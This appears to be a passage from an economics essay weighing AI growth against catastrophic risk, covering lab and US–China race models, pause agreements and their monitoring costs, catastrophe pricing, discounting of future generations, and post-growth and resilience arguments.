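Suppose racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 15 percent from its rival's, so that both firms' profits grow by 5 percent when both race. Safety improves at half the speed of a racing firm. If both firms slow down to match it, each gives up 2.5 points of profit growth a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10 points. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms' behavior depends on its size:

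- Below 2.5 percent a year, they race.
- Between 2.5 and 10 percent, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10 percent, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

A hazard of 1 percent a year, roughly what Hubinger's estimate implies, would not be enough to make these firms slow down. Firms that also cared about the public's losses would slow down at a lower hazard. If safety improved at four-fifths of racing speed instead of half, the two limits would fall to 1 and 4 percent, because firms would not have to slow down as much to match it.

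Secrecy makes cooperation harder. With the original 8 percent discount rate and 3 percent hazard, pacing works only if firms can't hide their progress for more than about 14 months. With a 2.6 percent hazard, the limit is three months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who work inside companies, because a firm has less reason to start racing in secret if it knows its rival will soon find out.

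### How long the US could wait

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI are mostly between three and eight months. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that, on December 3, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Benchmarks of released models can't show how far ahead either country's unreleased models are.

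If the US stopped, its lead would last longer than these figures suggest, because a follower learns partly by copying the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and depends more on its own research. In Gan's model of two countries, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops. This result requires copying to provide about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first. Gan inferred that share from the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time and did not measure it.

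If the same ratio holds, a three-month lead would allow a six-month pause, and an eight-month lead would allow a 16-month pause. If China relied entirely on its own research, a three-month lead would last only three months. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants could therefore use up the whole lead if US companies stopped completely, though he proposes slowing down instead.

In Gan's scenario, the world faces an 80 percent risk if both countries race. The risk falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year while continuing safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for a year. A careful leader therefore seems able to get most of the benefit by itself, but only under Gan's assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other country's. Without this assumption, the follower's AI remains dangerous after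 the leader finishes, and a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent risk, compared with 7 percent under the assumption. For a country acting alone, premise 4 depends heavily on whether a safe AI in one country could prevent a catastrophe in another.

Slowing down too much can also waste the lead. If the leader goes as slowly as it can without being overtaken, the risk falls only from 80 to 72 percent, because the follower spends longer developing dangerous AI. A somewhat faster pace lowers the risk to 57 percent. A monthly risk cap on the leader's labs raises the risk to 97 percent, because it slows them most at the end, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up.

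Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. If the follower would take 12 months to catch up, cutting its own research by 10 percent, for example by restricting chip exports, adds about 0.6 months. Cutting copying by 10 percent through better security adds about the same.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

An agreement with China could deter cheating without making it impossible. In the payoff table, a country that secretly races gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1.0 if its rival discovers the race and starts racing too. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. At that threshold, though, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

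Catching cheaters in time becomes harder as countries build more chips. A secret program in the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, 8.6 months after a year of further chip production, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have to find it faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, so the agreement can last about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the countries commit to equally good safety research as well as a pause, the agreement can last about 25 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

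Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. With the much higher risks from the development model, an agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. Before then, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to resume it, so cheating would go unpunished. When racing carries only a 25 percent risk in a single country, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts only a few days at the original monitoring cost.

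Countries with more similar computing power also have less time to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A limit on new chips would slow the loss of warning time but also reduce the computing power available to customers, so the agreement would reduce output further.

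The agreements between the US and China so far are much weaker. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should be kept "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these announcements limits the speed of development or provides for inspections. An incident channel could still build some of the trust that a later agreement would need.

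### The response to the call for pacing

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

Critics are right that a rule slowing every lab equally makes it harder for smaller companies to overtake the leaders, and large companies can more easily bear the cost of compliance. The leaders can also cite the race models to argue that having fewer competitors is safer. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a rule can both benefit the leaders and lower the risk, so companies' motives for supporting it don't determine whether it is worth having. Applying it only to the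 largest training runs would reduce the burden on small companies.

The leaders also have strong commercial reasons to keep going. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and they need better models to justify those prices. They also have to keep customers from switching to cheaper models with published weights. Trump opposes a slowdown and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

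On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

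Gan finds that better safety work alone would do little to stop the race. If every lab in the race model had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would respond by racing harder. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace of development.

### Taxes, liability, rules and agreements

A government could tax each lab for the hazard it creates. To offset the rivalry in Gan's model, the tax would have to make a lab treat a catastrophe as roughly 33 times as costly as losing its own business. A lab worth $1 trillion would then treat a catastrophe as a $33 trillion loss, which is only about 1 percent of the value of all American lives at $10 million each. The tax is easy to justify in principle, but the government would have to measure how much hazard each lab adds.

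A government could instead tax the winner's extra profits. In Gan's model, taking two-thirds of them would lower the risk from 75 to 49 percent, without anyone having to measure the hazard. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a voluntary version, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI.

Liability works best for accidents that leave courts and companies intact. A fine that only the responsible company pays gives it a reason to be careful, which the risk of a catastrophe shared by everyone may not. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after extinction no one would be left to sue. Legislators could partly solve this by fining companies for dangerous conduct before it does any harm.

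Common rules help most in Gan's model because no lab falls behind its rivals by obeying them. But each lab still has a reason to cheat, so the rules need inspections and penalties. The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants should cover agreements on research and safety standards, but not on prices or output.

If labs published their discoveries immediately and in full, none could get ahead of the others, which could also end the domestic race. But foreign rivals would get the same discoveries and could use them without following American rules.

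American taxes and rules don't bind Chinese labs, so their value depends on how far ahead the US is. Gan calculates that if American labs slowed to the pace that would be best for them without foreign competition, their foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months. The US could adopt a rule before reaching an agreement with China, but the two governments would then have about a year to reach one before the US had to speed up or fall behind.

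## Whether growth and extinction can be weighed on one scale

Economists compare a slowdown with the danger it might prevent by converting lost output, shorter lives and the chance of extinction into dollars or units of welfare. Many people distrust the result. Some think the numbers are too uncertain to use, and others think the calculation counts the wrong people or starts from the wrong goal.

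### Guessing the odds

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so published estimates are educated guesses. Giving up real output because of a guess can seem reckless.

But governments have to decide how much to spend on safety even if they refuse to estimate the benefit. A government that refuses to spend 1 percent of a year's GDP implicitly assumes that the money would lower everyone's chance of dying by less than about 1 in 12,000. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the economist Martin Weitzman complains that his colleagues often treat small, imprecise probabilities as if they were exactly zero.

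Someone who can't choose between two estimates of the risk can average them. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 10 percent, a person making a single decision should act as if it were 5.25 percent. Similarly, if a slowdown has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 1 point, it lowers the risk by 0.8 points on average.

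Slightly different guesses could make that average negative. The uncertainty therefore matters most for measures that might backfire, such as a pause by one company while its rivals continue, and much less for measures that can hardly make things worse, such as guarding model weights.

### The dismal theorem

Another worry is that very small chances of enormous losses will outweigh everything else in the calculation. Weitzman showed how this can happen in his "dismal theorem".

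Suppose gamma is 2. If a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable as it is today. If consumption falls to a hundredth, the extra unit becomes 10,000 times as valuable. Now suppose the chance of losing 90 percent of consumption is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing 99 percent is 1 in 10,000, and so on. Each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before it but adds ten times as much to the expected value of saving a unit for the future, so the total grows without limit.

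Such a distribution has a fat tail. A bell curve has thin tails, meaning that the probabilities fall so quickly that the worst outcomes hardly matter. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid because, even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from a limited record with few or no disasters. Once they allow that the curve could be much wider than it looks, the tail becomes fat, and no finite amount of data will make it thin again.

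To get a usable answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to survive. The answer depends heavily on that amount. If the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, his formula implies that people should give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is worth 100 times yearly consumption, which he considers a rough figure for an ordinary statistical life, they should give up 33 percent.

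The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk and the tails are fat. Other critics pointed out that even if the first dollar saved were infinitely valuable, people wouldn't have to save everything, just as someone dying of thirst would give anything for the first glass of water but not for the tenth. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds neither reply convincing. Fairly moderate risk aversion can be enough for the theorem to hold in a standard climate model, and the second reply assumes that people can save for the future with certainty. Millner thinks the sound criticism is that the value of an extra unit of consumption shouldn't rise without limit as people approach starvation.

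That criticism largely defeats the theorem when it is applied to human extinction. In Jones's models, death has a utility of zero, so the most people can lose is the value of the rest of their lives. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or $3.4 billion altogether. That is a lot for such a small chance, but not enough to outweigh everything else. Typical estimates of the risk from AI are thousands of times larger than one in a million, so the case for safety doesn't depend on the theorem.

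The problem returns if the whole long-term future counts in full, because then almost any chance of losing it outweighs ordinary costs. But a slowdown might also have a tiny chance of causing permanent stagnation or a worldwide dictatorship, and that chance would outweigh ordinary costs too. Weitzman raises the same difficulty about climate policy, since nuclear power and geoengineering carry catastrophic risks of their own. People would then have to compare the tiny probabilities, which are the numbers they know least about.

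### Pricing everyone's death at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that the figure doesn't show what someone would pay to avoid certain death. They cite a study that put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but the payment to avoid certain death at only $447,000. The payment is presumably lower because people facing certain death can pay only what they have.

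Adding the values together for a whole country also produces strange totals. At $10 million each, American lives are worth $3,400 trillion, which is more than a century of US GDP and more than Americans could ever pay.

Martin and Pindyck still use the figure for pandemics, because even a severe pandemic carries a fairly small risk for each person. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone, but beforehand each person still faces a limited risk, and most proposals would lower it by a few percentage points at most. Their model makes it possible to check how large the error is. With gamma at 2 and a statistical life worth seven times lifetime consumption, people would permanently give up this share of their consumption to remove a risk *p*:

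share given up = 7*p* / (1 + 7*p*)

The table compares this with the result of charging the same price for every percentage point of risk.

| Risk of death removed | Constant price | Martin and Pindyck's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 20% | 140% | 58% |

A constant price per percentage point works well for cuts in risk of up to about one point. For a 5-point cut, it overstates what people would pay by about a third, and for a 20-point cut, the implied payment is more than they have. Very large sacrifices are therefore harder to justify than a constant price suggests, but the case for modest ones is nearly unchanged.

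AI is also only one of several possible catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that governments can go wrong by judging each one separately. In its example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption, and gamma is 2. If people faced only one, they would give up 33 percent of their consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If they faced both, they would give up 40 percent to prevent one, because the other will leave them poorer and make the consumption they save more valuable. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both.

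Even if several catastrophes each look worth preventing at a cost of 35 percent of consumption, people should prevent only one, because paying for the first makes them poorer and another 35 percent cut would hurt more. Many small payments can cause the same problem. If people would give up to 2 percent of consumption to prevent each of a large number of catastrophes, and each costs 1.5 percent to prevent, they should prevent only 17.

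This effect is small for most AI safety measures because they cost little. Suppose people had already given up 10 percent of their consumption to protect themselves from pandemics and other dangers. With gamma at 2 and Jones's value of life, an AI safety measure would have to lower the risk by about 13 percent more to be worthwhile than if they had given up nothing. Separately, if there is a 10 percent chance that nuclear war or a pandemic will kill everyone anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe is worth about 10 percent less.

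Martin and Pindyck note that the ordinary rule, under which each danger can be judged separately, applies again if both the costs and the benefits are changes in the growth rate. Giving up AI growth to reduce the risk of extinction doesn't meet this condition, because extinction is much more than a fall in the growth rate.

### People who don't exist yet

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

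In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied whether 2,507 people in Britain and the United States saw human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most didn't see it as uniquely bad. More saw extinction that way when the question was about an animal species. When people imagine the end of humanity, they may therefore be thinking mainly of the suffering and deaths, and less of the generations that would never live.

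Whether Parfit is right depends partly on the discount rate. Suppose the world's population would otherwise stay at 8 billion, and that after the first war it grows by 1 percent a year. It would take about 460 years to return to 8 billion. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the first war destroys 98 percent as many discounted years of life as extinction does, but at 0.1 percent it destroys only 30 percent as many.

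Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount welfare just because it comes later. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The delay does not seem to excuse the technician. But at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 1,000 deaths two hundred years from now count as only 51 deaths today.

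Defenders of discounting usually argue that people do care more about the near future, and that a rate of zero could require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for a huge number of later ones. Climate economists had the same dispute. The Stern Review of 2007 used a rate close to zero and called for fast cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus used a higher rate and favored a slower start. Later generations will probably be richer, which is a separate reason to discount money, but being richer doesn't make their lives less valuable.

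The next table shows how much counting future people changes the value of preventing extinction. It assumes that the population stays constant, that a year of life is equally valuable whoever lives it, and that people alive today have 40 years left on average.

| Discount rate | Value compared with counting only people now alive | Cut in risk that justifies spending 1% of US GDP once |
|---|---|---|
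| Future people not counted | 1 | 0.0085 points |
| 3% | 1.8 times | 0.0046 points |
| 2% | 2.3 times | 0.0038 points |
| 1% | 3.5 times | 0.0024 points |
| 0.1% | 26 times | 0.0003 points |

Counting future people roughly doubles or triples the value of safety at ordinary discount rates, and it matters more than almost anything else in the calculation when the rate is near zero.

There are also ways to value future people without letting them dominate the comparison. Millner favors critical-level utilitarianism, which counts an additional life as good only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a threshold. In Jones's model, a year of life today has a utility of 6. If the threshold were 3, each lost year of future life would count half as much. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a view that goes further, on which extinction makes things neither better nor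 worse if all else is equal. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist. Extinction by AI would still be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed.

Of these objections, this one is the most likely to reverse the verdict on a long delay. In one version of Bostrom's basic model, even modest concern for later generations lengthened the best delay from eight months to 11 years. Governments may have less freedom to act on such concern, since Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies can't base policy on longtermism. Concern for future people is also a strong reason to avoid a permanent stop, because they would lose whatever safe AI could have given them.

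### Who gains and who agreed

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, but a catastrophe would also kill people who own nothing. If only half of humanity received the extra growth and the other half shared the risk without gaining anything, the break-even risk for growth of 10 percent in Jones's adoption model would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, with gamma at 2.

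Economists often answer that the winners could compensate the losers. At $10 million per life, compensating every American for a one-percentage-point risk of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion in total, slightly more than a year of US GDP. A government could perhaps afford this if AI made the economy several times larger. But nobody has promised to pay, and people in other countries can't vote for the government that would collect the money.

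Few people have agreed to the gamble either. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate power, resources and decision-making in "an engineering elite." Politicians could give the public more say through elections or citizens' assemblies, though these usually cover only one country.

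Some evidence suggests that the public would support giving up some economic growth for safety. The 2026 study *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* surveyed people in the United States and China. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 percent among Americans and 15 percent among Chinese participants. Most people wanted governments to invest much more in preventing extinction, but would make it the highest priority only if the chance were around 30 percent. These answers fit a moderate sacrifice of growth better than racing ahead or giving up everything for safety. However, they concern extinction from any cause, not just AI, and don't show how much growth people would sacrifice.

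The lack of consent is also a problem for a slowdown. People with fatal illnesses haven't agreed to wait longer for a cure, and poor people haven't agreed to wait for higher incomes. Since no policy will have everyone's agreement, requiring it would rule out slowing down as well as speeding up.

Asking people what they would pay doesn't fully solve this. Millner shows that when a society adds up everyone's preferences about catastrophes, the tiny minority who fear risk most can largely determine the total. A majority vote avoids that problem but ignores how strongly people feel. Fairness therefore reduces how much risk growth can justify, and it gives the people who profit from AI a special duty to pay for safety. It doesn't determine how long a slowdown should last.

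### If growth is the wrong goal

Some economists don't see slower growth as much of a sacrifice. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) draws on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. Its supporters argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, that more income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

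O'Neill and colleagues also think that an economy built around growth is likely to produce dangerous AI. Competition for profit and market share rewards speed, and a superintelligent AI that learned to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources. They want developers to replace optimizing with "satisficing," or meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They would limit the energy or computing power that AI can use, turn the main AI labs into nonprofits, and favor AI tools over autonomous agents. Limits on computing power could also slow AI down, much as pacing would.

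If extra income is worth nothing to people in rich countries, an AI that offers them only faster growth doesn't justify any risk. But much of AI's potential benefit is medical. With gamma at 2, longer lives account for nearly all of the risk that Jones's planner would accept from an AI that halves mortality. The post-growth argument therefore removes most of the case for taking risks to get richer, but it does little to weaken the medical case.

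The claim about income is also disputed. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers have found that people report greater life satisfaction as income rises, and they found no sign of a level at which this stops. Post-growth economists criticize growth in wealthy countries, so their argument doesn't make a delay less harmful for people who are still poor.

Their environmental point deserves more attention than it gets in most AI growth models. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year for 30 years becomes more than 17 times as large. Even if each dollar of output then needed only a quarter as much energy, total energy use would more than quadruple. Cheap clean power could prevent much of the environmental damage, but if it didn't, some of the output lost in a slowdown would not have been worth the damage from producing it.

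The claim that a post-growth economy would build safer AI is less convincing. AI companies don't train their models to maximize GDP, and governments can race for military reasons even without a profit motive. The Soviet Union had no private arms companies and still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Nonprofit labs might compete less with each other, but their governments could still push them to go faster.

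### If growth and safety don't conflict

The choice between growth and safety might also be partly false. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They argue that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both mistakenly treat capabilities as the only thing that determines how AI affects society. The executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and the critics concentrate on slowing capabilities.

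Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Clinical trials would delay even a superintelligence's cures, so the researchers want to ask how hospitals and regulators could test drugs faster, for instance with computer simulations. Such reforms could produce growth and save lives even if frontier development slowed.

If institutions set the pace of economic growth, slowing AI also reduces output less. Under a forecast of 10 percent growth, a one-year delay in AI that set the economy back only three months would lower later output by 1.9 percent, compared with 7.3 percent if it set the economy back a full year.

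Improving safety can speed up AI adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations adopt AI slowly for high-stakes work largely because of safety concerns. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool missed two-thirds of cases. Making such a tool more reliable would save lives and probably win more customers, so that kind of safety work can pay for itself.

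But a hospital can't learn from ordinary use whether a more advanced model would one day help cause a catastrophe, so customers who want reliable products will pay for only some of the safety work that matters. As Jones pointed out, slow institutions also delay AI's benefits more than some of its dangers.

Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them away from dangerous people. Defenses such as secure software and fast vaccine production would be useful whoever was right about superintelligence, though they would help less against a catastrophe that left no survivors.

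Better defenses would leave less risk for a slowdown to remove. If the risk is 5 percent, a slowdown that removes a fifth of it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. If better defenses have already cut the risk to 3 percent, the same slowdown lowers it by only 0.6 points. Governments should therefore strengthen cheap defenses before they give up growth for a long delay. But defenses take years to build, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time," so a short slowdown could be worth more if a government used it to build defenses.
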